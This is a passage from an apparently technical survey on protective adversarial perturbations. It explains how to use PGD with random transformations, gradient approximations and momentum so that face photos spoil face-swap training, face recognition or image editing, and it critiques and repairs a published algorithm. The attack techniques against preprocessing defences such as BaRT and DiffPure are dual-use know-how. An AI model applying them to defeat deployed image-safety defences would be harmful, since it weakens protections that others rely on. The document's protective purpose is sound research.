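| Up to 1 pixel either way | 80% | 99% |
| Up to 4 pixels either way | −11% | 88% |

If the loop includes no shifts, the attack may produce fine stripes, and a crop that is 4 pixels off will reverse their effect. Only coarse stripes work across a wide range of shifts, so a range wider than necessary rules out fine patterns that would have worked on the real photo.

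Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, show what happens when the choice is too narrow. They ran PGD at ε = 4 through one kind of processing and tested the images after other kinds. One version of the loop used a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 5 by 5 block around it. Another used DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier. The table gives the share of images that an ordinary classifier got wrong:

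| Processing before classification | Unperturbed images | PGD with no processing in the loop | PGD through the mean filter | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100% | 94.2% |
| JPEG at quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure, a slower diffusion purifier | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |

The perturbation made through the mean filter worked perfectly against that filter but was almost useless against DiffPure. It also lost half its effect on unprocessed images, so the loop should sometimes skip the transformation. The perturbation made through DDIM did much better, which suggests that optimizing through one demanding transformation can help a perturbation survive several milder ones. Its result on DiffPure is less surprising than its result on JPEG, because DDIM and DiffPure work in similar ways.

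New random draws from the same ranges would not have revealed the mean filter's weakness. The protector should therefore test with kinds of processing that were left out of the loop, such as a second face detector, another resizing function or a different compression format.

The ranges also have a natural upper limit, because a protector gains little by preparing for processing so heavy that it spoils the misuser's own pictures. BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) is a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image. In *DRIFT*'s tests, a ResNet classifier got only 50.8% of unperturbed images right after five of these transformations and 38.1% after ten, compared with 84.7% with milder filters.

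### How many samples per step

With a fixed number of gradient computations, the loop can take many steps with one random transformation each, or fewer steps that each average the gradients from several. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, measuring computation as steps times samples. They began with a classifier that rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90° either way. With 50 gradients per image, 50 steps of one sample and 10 steps of five samples both fooled the model every time, and both reached a chosen wrong class 99% of the time.

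They also reran published attacks on several defences without averaging:

| Defence | Published attack, steps × samples | Success | Without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
| Randomly switched-off neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| Detector that tests images with random noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

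Breaking the resizing defence took 200 gradients per image, compared with the 30,000 that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used. As with diverse inputs, one sample per step can be enough because the averaging happens across steps. However, the success rates were so close to 100% that averaging more samples per step could hardly raise them, so these tests could easily miss a modest benefit.

Averaging several gradients per step did help when the randomness was large. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values on a 0–1 scale. Using 1,000 gradients per image, their attack reached the target class 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten samples, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one sample. With half as much noise, one sample per step worked well if the attack ran for enough steps.

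The step size should change with the number of samples per step. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports in its appendix that one-sample runs work better with small steps, while runs that average gradients over several samples work better with larger ones, probably because averaged gradients are less noisy. Comparing the two at the same step size can therefore be unfair to one.

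Two later studies varied the number of samples but kept the number of steps the same, so more samples also meant more computation. *DRIFT* gives the accuracy that its defence kept under attack, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues give the attack's success rate after DiffPure and the time per image:

| Samples per step | Accuracy of *DRIFT*, ε = 4 | Accuracy of *DRIFT*, ε = 8 | Success after DiffPure | Time per image |
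|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 49.0% | 2.2 minutes |
| 5 | 57.6% | 37.5% | 63.6% | 2.3 minutes |
| 10 | 44.4% | 24.8% | 67.4% | 21.4 minutes |
| 20 | 38.6% | 18.5% | – | – |

*DRIFT* passes each image through one of several small filters, trained so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes averaging over samples unusually valuable. The running times matter more to someone protecting photos. Going from one sample to five added almost no time, because the graphics card could process five copies at once. Ten copies did not fit in its memory, and the run took nine times as long. A sensible rule is to use as many samples as fit in one batch and to use any further computing time for more steps.

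### When one-sample steps cancel out

Because PGD under the ℓ∞ norm keeps only the sign of each gradient component, one-sample steps can fail completely. In the earlier two-pixel example, where a program swaps the values half the time, the gradient is (3, −2) in the original order and (−2, 3) after a swap. The signs are opposite, so one-sample steps starting from the original image only move back and forth along the line between (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where the average gain is zero. Averaging the two gradients before taking the sign leads to (1, 1) instead.

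Taking the sign of each draw's gradient gives every draw equal weight, however large its gradient is. If the swap happens 45% of the time instead, most draws favour (1, −1), although (1, 1) has twice the average gain. When nearly all draws agree on the sign, counting signs gives the same answer as averaging gradients. That may be why one sample was enough for most of the defences that Gao and colleagues tested.

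Averaging a few random draws only partly solves the problem, because the draws may all come from the same order. For a swap that happens half the time, this is how far an average step moves each value in the right direction:

| Samples per step | Average progress, as a share of a full step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 50 | 84% |

Two samples that always include one of each order would make full progress every time. The same idea works for real transformations, such as by pairing each clockwise rotation with an anticlockwise one, or drawing one scale from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half.

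### Momentum and other ways to reduce the noise

The problem in this example is that the gradient has high variance, so it differs widely between draws. Each entry has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Averaging K independent samples divides the standard deviation by √K, so it takes 25 samples to reduce it to 0.5, the same size as the mean.

Momentum reduces the noise without computing extra gradients, as long as the loop adds up the gradients before taking the sign. If the gradient alternates between (3, −2) and (−2, 3) and μ = 1, the running totals are (3, −2), (1, 1), (4, −1), (2, 2), (5, 0) and (3, 3), and both entries stay positive from then on. Adding up the signs instead would give (0, 0) at every second step. With μ = 0.9, momentum reduces the variance as much as averaging 19 independent gradients would, if the true gradient has changed little over the last few dozen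 steps.

The strongest evidence that these details matter comes from Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They built a classifier that averages its predictions over 20 randomly transformed copies of each image, using 33 kinds of transformation. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an ordinary EOT attack at ε = 16 left 70.79% accuracy. Their own attack left 6.34%. It made four changes:

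- It averaged the logits of ten copies and then computed a margin loss, instead of averaging ten cross-entropy losses.
- Within each step, all ten copies went through the transformations in the same order.
- It gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts around some of its layers.
- It kept six momentum totals with different values of μ and used their average, a method called AggMo.

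The loss and the optimiser account for only part of the 64-point drop, because sharing the order of transformations alone lowered accuracy under the ordinary attack from 70.79% to 51.44%. Momentum was especially important. Accuracy fell to 23% with AggMo and the original loss, but without momentum it was 51% even with the new loss and the skip-connection change. Momentum with a single μ also helped, but the best value varied between settings, so the attack combines six.

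The loss also determined whether extra samples helped the attack. In runs of 200 steps, going from 5 to 20 samples lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5% with the margin loss on averaged logits, but accuracy rose slightly, from 74.8% to 76.1%, with averaged cross-entropy losses.

These gains may not carry over to other models. On CIFAR-10, the full attack lowered accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%. It was also slow on Imagenette, where accuracy was still falling after a thousand steps.

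AutoAttack did far worse on Imagenette, leaving the model with 85.46% accuracy even with ten samples per gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to one lucky draw of the random transformations. A protector's loop should therefore keep going after the first transformed copy fools the model.

Another approach samples gradients at several nearby images and uses them to correct the current gradient. *DRIFT* tested this against its defence on the same ResNet classifier, with attacks computed on the undefended model. The defended model's accuracy was 76.2% under PGD, 67.2% under the momentum attack, and 53.4% under momentum with five nearby samples per step. The last attack used several times as many gradients as the others. Because the undefended model has no random filters, the improvement came from better transfer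 to the defended model. A protector who has only a surrogate model also needs attacks that transfer well.

### How the gradient passes through a transformation

Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry the gradient from the transformed image, t(x), back to the original pixels:

∇ₓ L(t(x)) = Jᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient with respect to the transformed image. J is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output value i changes as input value j increases. The program can compute the product without storing the whole table.

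For resizing, rotation and warping, these rates are easy to find. For each output pixel, the program computes a point in the original picture and reads the value there. The point usually falls between pixels, so bilinear sampling takes a weighted average of the nearest four. At the point (10.25, 20.5), this gives

output = 0.375·x(10, 20) + 0.375·x(10, 21) + 0.125·x(11, 20) + 0.125·x(11, 21)

If the gradient for this output pixel is 4, backpropagation adds 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to the gradients of the four original pixels. An affine map (a combination of scaling, rotation, shearing and shifting) computes all the points with one formula, while a warp moves each point by its own amount. In both cases the random draw only sets the weights, so the image gradient is exact however complicated the warp is. Pixels outside the crop get a gradient of zero, so their values do not change in that step.

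The transformation has to run inside the library that computes the gradients. If the program passes the image to ordinary photo software and back, the library has no record of how the output depends on the original pixels.

A finite-difference check can catch such faults. It moves the image a small distance η forwards and backwards along a direction v of length 1, with the same random draw both times, and compares

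[ L(t(x + ηv)) − L(t(x − ηv)) ] / 2η

with the slope that the gradient predicts, which is the sum of gᵢvᵢ with g now the gradient for the original pixels. *DRIFT* used random directions and found typical mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because slopes in random directions are tiny. For a gradient of length 1.67, the median in that test, the typical slope is only about 0.004 in a colour image 224 pixels on each side. If v points along the gradient itself, the predicted slope is the full 1.67, and a faulty gradient is much easier to notice.

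### JPEG and other steps without a useful gradient

JPEG compression turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency values, divides them by numbers that depend on the quality setting, and rounds the results. Rounding is the obstacle. Its output stays the same under almost every small change, so its gradient is zero. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced it with a formula from earlier work by Shin and Song:

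smooth round(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For x = 2.4, this rounding approximation gives 2.064 instead of 2. Its slope there is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 instead of 0, so the loop can backpropagate through the whole compression step. Testing should still use real JPEG files.

Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real transformation when computing the loss and uses a substitute only for the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity, which treats the output as equal to the input. This is reasonable for JPEG because each output pixel stays close to the input pixel at the same position. In *DRIFT*, PGD with this substitute reduced the accuracy of four JPEG-protected classifiers to zero.

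The identity fails as a substitute for the real gradient when the transformation changes the picture a lot. After a crop or rotation, it assigns gradient entries to the wrong pixels. It also works poorly with diffusion purifiers. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used it in place of the real gradient through DDIM, attack success after DiffPure fell from 63.6% to 15.8%.

Some researchers train a small network to imitate each transformation and use that network's gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on their own version of BaRT, again on Imagenette at ε = 16. The table shows the accuracy that remained after 40 steps of PGD:

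| Gradient used in the attack | BaRT with only differentiable transformations | Full BaRT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.43% | 88.10% |
| Exact | 26.06% | not available |
| Identity | 41.25% | 36.49% |
| Mostly learned approximations | 65.28% | 52.32% |
| Exact where possible, learned elsewhere | – | 25.24% |

The learned approximations worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel of the approximating network depends only on inputs fewer than 11 pixels away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels across a 224-pixel image. The networks were also trained on untransformed images, but the attack gave them partly transformed ones, and one bad approximation in a chain of ten can spoil the whole gradient. Their mean squared error was below 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, but an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of about 25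 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than the attack's budget.

An approximation should replace only the steps that have no useful gradient. In *DRIFT*, using the identity as the approximation where an exact gradient existed weakened the attack, leaving the ResNet model with 60.2% accuracy instead of 53.8%.

### Common symptoms and fixes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation works on the saved photo but fails after processing | The loop lacks that kind of processing, or its range is too narrow | Add it, and test on kinds that the loop never used |
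| The perturbation works only after processing | The loop never draws the unchanged photo | Include it among the transformations |
| The perturbation is weak under every condition | The ranges are too wide | Measure what real software does and narrow the ranges |
| The average loss goes up and down without rising | One-sample steps cancel out, or the gradients are too noisy | Average before taking the sign, pair opposite draws, add momentum or use smaller steps |
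| Extra samples make no difference | The draws already agree, or the loss wastes the extra samples | Take more steps, or average the logits before computing the loss |
| The perturbation forms a regular grid of dots | The resizing function skips pixels | Turn on antialiasing |
| The whole gradient is zero | Rounding, or a transformation outside the gradient library | Use smooth rounding or BPDA, or move the transformation into the library |
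| The attack fails with crops or rotations but works without them | The identity sends gradients to the wrong pixels | Use exact gradients through bilinear sampling |

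## The transformation-aware method for spoiling face-swap training

Yang and colleagues used PGD with random transformations to perturb face photos so that they work poorly as training data. The protector publishes only perturbed photos. If someone collects these and trains a GAN face-swap model on them, the resulting fakes should have visible flaws. The paper appeared in 2020, and a conference version followed in July 2021.

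The Chinese survey *人脸深度伪造主动防御技术综述* (roughly, "A survey of proactive defences against face deepfakes") reports that the most widely used approach is to perturb photos so that a finished model produces spoiled output when a misuser gives it one. That approach does not help here, because the finished model receives unperturbed photos of the other person, so any damage must already be in the model's weights.

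### What face-swap training does to a photo

The public program *faceswap GAN* has the same general design as the one that Yang and colleagues studied. It finds the faces in a video, aligns them and resizes them to 256 by 256 pixels. Each time it uses a face in training, it changes the picture at random:

1. It rotates the face by up to 10° either way, scales it by up to 10%, shifts it by up to 5% and mirrors it half the time.
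2. It lays a grid of 5 by 5 points over the face, moves each point by a random amount and bends the picture to match. The standard deviation of these movements is between 5 and 6.2 pixels.
3. It samples the result at the model's resolution, which is 64 by 64 pixels by default and can be 128 or 256.

The program also makes a second copy at about the same scale and position but without the bending. A perturbed photo therefore affects training in three places. The bent copy is the encoder's input, and the unbent copy is both the picture the decoder is trained to reproduce and the discriminator's example of a real face.

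The bending is hard on fine patterns. Suppose, as in the earlier example with stripes, that a perturbation works by lining up with a fixed pattern in the frame. If random shifts have a standard deviation of σ pixels, the average effect of stripes that repeat every P pixels shrinks by a factor of exp(−2π²σ²/P²). For σ = 5.6, the middle of the program's range, this gives:

| Stripes repeat every | Average effect that remains |
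|---|---|
| 8 pixels | less than 0.01% |
| 16 pixels | 9% |
| 32 pixels | 55% |
| 64 pixels | 86% |

Real networks lose less than this, because they also respond to textures anywhere in the frame. But an attack is pushed toward coarse patterns only if its computation includes the bending.

Resolution also affects how many pixels each pass uses. At 64 pixels, neighbouring sampling points are about 2.4 to 3 pixels apart in the larger picture. Bilinear sampling reads only the four pixels around each point, so a single pass skips between a third and just over half of the pixels. Drawing a new transformation at each step helps here, because different pixels receive a gradient each time. At 128 pixels, the points are at most about 1.5 pixels apart, so each pass uses every pixel in the sampled area.

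### Why raising the discriminator's loss might spoil training

Yang and colleagues take a pretrained discriminator, D, and look for the perturbation that makes its loss on a real photo, −log D, as high as possible on average over random transformations:

max over δ in the ε-ball of [ average over t of −log D(t(x + δ)) ]

A successful perturbation makes this discriminator take the real photo for a fake.

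The misuser then trains a new model with these photos labeled as real. The new discriminator has to accept patterns that would normally mark a face as fake. The generator learns what a real face looks like from the discriminator, so it should learn to produce distorted faces.

There is a gap in this argument. The attack works on a discriminator with fixed weights, but the misuser's discriminator changes throughout training and sees the perturbed photos again and again. What the protector actually wants is

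max over δ of damage(θ*(δ)), where θ*(δ) is the model's weights after training on x + δ

Computing that gradient exactly would mean working backwards through the whole training run, which lasts 30,000 iterations in one example from the *faceswap GAN* documentation. Using the fixed discriminator instead takes less computation, but it could work poorly, because training on perturbed images is also the standard way to make a model resist them. Finding out whether it works requires training the face-swap model on the perturbed photos, and Yang and colleagues ran such experiments.

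### Algorithm 1 and the repairs it needs

For each photo, Algorithm 1 in the paper works as follows:

1. Begin with the photo and the pretrained discriminator.
2. Draw one random transformation and apply it to the current image.
3. Compute the discriminator's loss on the transformed copy, with "real" as the correct answer.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the untransformed image, and add a multiple of it to the image.
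5. Clip the result, and repeat from 2 with a new transformation.

This is the EOT loop with one sample per step, but the printed version has two faults. First, the loop adds the gradient itself, while Equation 3 of the paper takes its sign. Suppose a gradient entry is 0.001 and the step size is 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. Without the sign, the pixel value moves by 0.00001 per step, or 0.001 after 100 steps. That is about a quarter of one grey level, which rounding removes when the program saves the file. With the sign, the value would reach the edge of an ε-ball of 0.1 in ten steps.

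The clip is also wrong as written, because it applies the budget to the image instead of to its difference from the original. With ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, a pixel value of 0.6 should stay between 0.5 and 0.7. Limiting the value itself to 0.1 would turn the whole photo nearly black, or flat grey on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiments presumably used correct code, since the damage would have been obvious.

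A paper from the same year, Segalis and Galili (2020), in *OGAN*, prints the PGD update correctly. With both faults repaired, the method of Yang and colleagues becomes:

```
z = clip(x + random(-eps, eps), lo, hi)     # random start
repeat T times:
    g = 0
    for each surrogate discriminator D:     # just one in Algorithm 1
        t = new random transformation
        h = gradient of -log D(t(z)) with respect to z
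        g = g + h / length(h)               # equal weight for each model
    z = z + alpha * sign(g)                 # the sign the printed loop lacks
    z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)           # limits the change
    z = clip(z, lo, hi)                     # valid pixel values
return z
```

The random start and the division by the gradient's length are additions. With one discriminator, the division has no effect because taking the sign discards the length. With several discriminators, it prevents the one with the largest gradients from determining every step.

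The gradient can round to zero when D is very confident, as it can with cross-entropy in a classifier. Lowering the raw score that D converts into a probability avoids this.

Anyone running the code first needs to settle which pixel scale the paper's budgets use. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger budget, 0.1, equals 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, and the smaller, 0.05, equals 12.75. If they run from −1 to 1, as they do inside the public face-swap program, the budgets equal 12.75 and about 6.4. Judging by Xu and colleagues' test with volunteers, many people would probably notice a perturbation at the larger budget on either scale, at least with the original alongside.

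The earlier evidence on loops that apply one transformation per step favours many small steps. With a budget of 12.75, a sensible first attempt would be 100 to 200 steps of about 1.3 each.

### The ensemble version

For the black-box setting, Yang and colleagues also propose an ensemble version, which computes one perturbation against several face-swap models. They hope that a pattern that raises the loss of several discriminators will also affect one the protector has never seen.

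A perturbation optimized against several models is usually weaker against each one than a perturbation made for that model alone. Averaging over transformations involves a similar trade-off.

The ensemble also adds work, because the protector has to obtain or train every surrogate. Segalis and Galili say that training one face-swap model takes several days on high-end graphics cards. Once the discriminators exist, perturbing the photos takes little computation by comparison. Perturbing 400 photos for 200 steps each against one discriminator requires computing 80,000 gradients through a fairly small network.

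### How the experiments measured damage

Yang and colleagues tested 16 pairs of faces, with about 400 images of each face. They used two resolutions and trained eight models per pair, or 128 models in total. The budgets were 0.1 and 0.05, and random noise served as a control. They used two automatic measures to compare the faces synthesized by models trained on altered photos with those from models trained on clean photos.

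One measure is high-frequency intensity. Any picture is a sum of broad and fine wave patterns, and a Fourier transform computes the strength of each. A row of pixel values such as 120, 120, 120, 120 contains no fine pattern. The row 128, 112, 128, 112 has the same average, but its values alternate between 8 above and 8 below it. This is a pattern of strength 8 at the highest frequency a digital picture can hold. Grain, speckles and jagged edges all add high-frequency intensity, so a rise can indicate visible flaws.

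However, the measure rises with facial detail as well as with flaws, because eyelashes, hair and skin pores also consist of fine patterns. Low-resolution face-swap models tend to produce overly smooth faces, so for these models a moderate rise could even mean a sharper and more convincing fake.

The other measure is the score from a detector of manipulated images, where a higher score means stronger signs of manipulation. This measure is closer to what a protector cares about, but a relative rise in the score doesn't show how many more fakes the detector would catch. If the threshold is 0.5, a 28% rise takes a score of 0.45 to 0.58, so the detector catches the fake, but it takes a score of 0.30 only to 0.38, so the fake still passes.

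### What the experiments found

The table shows how much high-frequency intensity rose compared with training on clean photos.

| Photos used in training | Rise in high-frequency intensity |
|---|---|
| PGD with transformations, ε = 0.1 | 59% |
| PGD with transformations, ε = 0.05 | 16% |
| Ensemble version | 52% |
| Random noise | 24% in the text, about 29% from the table's rows |

Yang and colleagues give the figure for random noise as 24% in their text, but the individual results in their table work out at about 29%. The difference matters because noise is the baseline for judging PGD. If the noise figure is 29%, a model trained on PGD photos had about 23% more high-frequency intensity than one trained on noisy photos (1.59 ÷ 1.29), or about 28% more if the figure is 24%. Either way, PGD adds much less than 59% beyond the effect of noise.

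Halving the budget reduced the rise from 59% to 16%. The smaller budget is more likely to be acceptable on a portrait, but its effect was smaller than that of the random noise. Someone who lowers ε until the photo looks clean may therefore get very little protection.

The manipulation detector's score rose by 28% on average, which agrees with the other measure. For one face, however, the score fell, meaning the detector found fewer signs of manipulation with the protection than without it. The average is therefore a limited guide to how well the method will work for a particular person.

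In the black-box setting, which most protectors face, the gains were small and mixed. The ensemble's 52% shows that a perturbation can work on several models without losing much strength, but not that it works on unfamiliar ones. GAN training also varies from run to run, so a small difference between two models could easily come from their random starting weights. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how large that variation is.

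### Why random noise is a strong control

Random noise was competitive with PGD in these tests. For the target face labelled M2 at a resolution of 128, it raised high-frequency intensity more than PGD did.

The way a GAN trains may explain this. The discriminator receives the noisy photos as examples of real faces and learns to associate grain with real faces. It then classifies smooth synthesized faces as fake, so the generator learns to add grain. No gradient attack is necessary, because any texture shared by all the photos would have the same effect.

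If each of 400 photos has its own random pattern of +0.1 and −0.1, the average of the 400 patterns is typically only 0.005 in size, so a decoder that learns to reconstruct what the photos have in common would drop most of the noise. PGD perturbations computed against a single discriminator may be similar across photos. Averaging would then not remove them, which would give PGD a real advantage over random noise. Measuring the correlation between different photos' perturbations would be a quick way to check for this similarity.

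If this explanation is right, part of the 59% is grain that the model copied from its training photos. A slightly grainy fake may still be convincing, because low-quality video is often grainy and the misuser can smooth the finished video with an ordinary filter.

A fair control must also be as large as the attack's perturbation. PGD usually changes most pixel values by the full ε. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to +ε has only about 58% of the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation that changes every value by ε. Randomly adding +ε or −ε to each pixel value gives a control that closely matches the attack in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norm.

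### Comparisons still missing

Yang and colleagues emphasize the transformations in their title but do not report a run of ordinary PGD without them, so their experiments measure the combined effect of PGD and the transformations. There is good reason to expect the transformations to help, because Kurakin and colleagues found that processing destroys many iterative perturbations. But the transformations also weaken the perturbation, and the results don't show whether there was a net gain or how large it was. An appendix compares PGD with FGSM and other attacks, but this does not isolate the effect of the transformations.

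An experiment that separates the contributions would train face-swap models on five versions of the same photos:

- clean;
- with random changes of +ε or −ε;
- with FGSM;
- with PGD and no transformations;
- with PGD and transformations.

All four altered versions would have the same budget, and each model would need several training runs. If ordinary PGD worked as well as the full method, the protector could leave out the transformations. If noise worked as well, the protector could also leave out the surrogate model and protect photos in a fraction of a second.

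There is no human study either. A face swap succeeds if people believe it, and neither measure tests that. The earlier evidence on visibility showed that simple pixel measures can badly mispredict what people see, and there is no reason to trust them more for fakes than for perturbed photos. A useful test would show volunteers unlabeled fakes from all five kinds of model, in random order, and ask which look real. It would also ask them to rate the protected photos, since a method that spoils the photo as much as the fake is of little use.

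### Whether perturbations survive training

Yang and colleagues also looked at what happens when the misuser mixes clean photos with perturbed ones. This is the usual case, because most people have years of unprotected photos online and friends who post more. The best figures on a mixed training set come from Segalis and Galili, who studied a related problem.

The researchers wanted to protect a video of person A from a misuser who replaces A's face with B's. Here the perturbed frames are the model's input when the misuser makes the swap, and they may also be in its training data. The researchers collected about 5,000 face images of A and perturbed the 444 that came from the video, about 9%, with a budget of only 2 on the 0–255 scale. To test the whole process, they pasted the perturbed faces back into the video and extracted them again with a face detector before training.

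One of their attacks used 1,000 steps of PGD to push the swapped face as far as possible from the one the model would have produced without a perturbation. They then trained new face-swap models for 200,000 iterations, with or without the perturbed images in the training set.

The other attack, OGAN, takes the training into account. It alternately updates a network that produces perturbations and a face-swap model. The face-swap model trains on the latest perturbed images, and the perturbing network is updated so that its changes still work. This approximately solves the problem with θ*(δ) above. Each frame gets its own target distortion, a random rotation of up to 10° and a shift of up to a tenth of the picture's width, so that the swapped face changes angle and position from frame to frame.

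To measure this, they computed how much perturbing the original video increased the difference between consecutive frames of the swapped video. The table shows the increase. The first column gives the type of face-swap model, and C is another person whose face the misuser might insert.

| Model and swap | PGD, perturbed images not in training | PGD, in training | OGAN, not in training | OGAN, in training |
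|---|---|---|---|---|
| dfl-h128, A to B | 27.0% | 1.9% | 18.4% | 6.1% |
| dfl-h128, A to C | 7.8% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| dfl-sae, A to B | 23.2% | 5.9% | 16.9% | 7.5% |
| realface, A to B | 35.9% | 15.9% | 28.0% | 14.9% |

Training on the perturbed images removed 93% of PGD's effect on the model in the top row and 56% of its effect on the most vulnerable model. OGAN lost between 47% and 69% of its effect. It was weaker than PGD on all four models when the perturbed images were not in the training set, but stronger on three of them when they were. With further training on the first model, both effects levelled off after about 300,000 iterations. After 500,000, PGD still caused an increase of 2.1% and OGAN an increase of 5.4%.

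Segalis and Galili describe the remaining distortions as highly noticeable and offer demonstration videos, but they do not report viewer ratings. The difference between frames increased by only 2%, so such ratings are needed to show whether people notice the distortions.

These results raise doubts about the method of Yang and colleagues, because they show a face-swap model learning to cope with a fixed set of perturbed images. They do not refute it, because the budget was at least six times smaller than 0.1 and the attack did not use random transformations. Yang and colleagues also want a different kind of damage, which has to appear when the input is clean. But the comparison between PGD and OGAN suggests that an attack should include the misuser's training in its loop, whereas Algorithm 1 holds the discriminator fixed.

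In this experiment, 91% of A's images were clean, so the model had plenty of undamaged material from which to learn A's face. Yang and colleagues' method depends on damaging the training set, so clean photos should weaken it more than they weaken an attack that also acts on the input.

### Spoiling the training set through the face detector

Another way to damage training is to stop the misuser's software from finding the faces. Yang and colleagues had dismissed this approach, but Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) pursued it in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* with a method called FacePoison. Here too, the protector can change only their own photos, and only before uploading them.

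Face-swap programs usually collect their training faces with an automatic detector. If a perturbation makes the detector miss the face or mark the wrong part of the picture, the training set fills with crops of background, hair and partial faces. The attack doesn't need to target the GAN, whose training is hard to predict.

FacePoison attacks the detector's internal features instead of its final output. Zhu and colleagues chose these features because detectors differ in their final stages but mostly use one of four common network designs for the earlier ones. The attack measures the similarity between the deep features of the original and perturbed photos, and uses the gradient of this similarity to identify the important features. It then weakens those and strengthens the rest. An attack of this kind needs a random start because the gradient of the similarity is zero at the original photo.

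They tested the method on five detectors and eleven face-swap models, both during training and when the finished model was in use, and report that it lowered the quality of the fakes. An extension for video computes the perturbation for one frame and shifts it to follow the motion in neighbouring frames, which saves most of the computation.

The weakness of this approach is that the misuser can notice it. Someone who finds a folder full of background crops can switch to another detector or mark the faces by hand, which is tedious for 400 photos but possible. Users who follow the *faceswap GAN* documentation move the extracted faces into the training folders manually, so they will probably look at them. Damage inside the GAN is harder to notice, because the misuser sees only a poor result after a long training run and may blame the settings.

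### Limits that the authors name, and newer face-swap models

Yang and colleagues name new types of face-swap models as a limit of their method. That limit has become more important since 2020. *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025) describes leading face-swap systems as increasingly based on diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. It also notes that attacks on diffusion models typically need access to a particular model's design and weights, so the black-box problem remains.

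Subject-agnostic programs need only a single photo of a person, so there is no training on that person's photos to spoil. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) describes how newer programs use an identity encoder, a network that turns a face into numbers describing whose face it is, and pass those numbers to the generator. A perturbation could still make the identity encoder produce the wrong numbers, but the attack would need a different loss.

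Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that the owner fixes the perturbation when releasing the photo and cannot optimise it again, while the misuser can choose new software or clean the photo at any time. In their survey of protective perturbations, they found that most tests still assume a misuser who adapts only weakly or not at all. They regard the black-box setting as the demanding test for protection, and Yang and colleagues' method has its weakest results in that setting.

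## Changing the loss to protect against face recognition and image generators

The PGD loop can protect a photo against models that do very different jobs. The step, the projection and the clipping stay the same, and so does the general objective:

max over δ in the ε-ball of [ average over t of Loss(M(t(x + δ))) ]

M is the model we want to protect the photo against, and t is again a random transformation. Yang and colleagues used a face-swap discriminator as M. Protecting against a recognition system or an image editor requires a different M, a different loss and often different transformations.

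### Tools that need only one photo

Spoiling the training set does not work against subject-agnostic face-swap programs, which need only one source photo. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) say this design is now dominant, and their paper *ID-Eraser* lists eight such programs, including SimSwap from 2020 and CanonSwap from 2025. Some use GANs and others use diffusion, so *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) tests its protection on one program of each kind.

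Photo editing needs even less preparation. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial editors, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, that let anyone upload a picture and type the change they want. As with single-photo face swaps, the perturbation has to work on a model that has already been trained.

Personalisation still involves training on photos of the person. Someone misusing the technique fine-tunes a text-to-image model to show that person in new scenes. DreamBooth, a common personalisation method, needs only a handful of photos, while Yang and colleagues used about 400 per face.

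### Pushing a face's embedding away

A face-recognition model turns a photo into an embedding, a list of typically 128 or 512 numbers. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. To identify someone, the system looks for the stored embeddings nearest to the new photo's embedding.

Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, measure the distance between two photos as

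D(x₁, x₂) = ‖ f(x₁)/‖f(x₁)‖₂ − f(x₂)/‖f(x₂)‖₂ ‖₂²

where f is the model. This equals 2 − 2cos φ, with φ the angle between the two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The simplest protective loss pushes the photo away from itself:

max over δ in the ε-ball of D(x + δ, x)

This loss needs a random start, because its gradient is zero at the original photo. To push the embedding towards a chosen point v instead, the loop minimises the distance between f(x + δ) and v.

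Evtimov and colleagues tested the first loss on 19 people with 50 photos each. When all of a person's stored photos were perturbed, they almost never appeared among the closest matches to a new picture of that person. When a quarter of the photos stayed clean, the system became much more likely to find the person, so perturbing only new photos is not enough.

FoggySight tries to solve this by having other people upload decoys. Volunteers perturb photos of themselves so that the embeddings land near those of the protected person, and a search then returns many different names. The loss is

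min over δ in the ε-ball of [ average over t of the sum over j of D(f_j(t(x + δ)), v) ]

where D compares the embedding with v, the average of the protected person's embeddings, and the f_j are several surrogate models. At each of 2,000 steps, the program drew one random transformation that combined:

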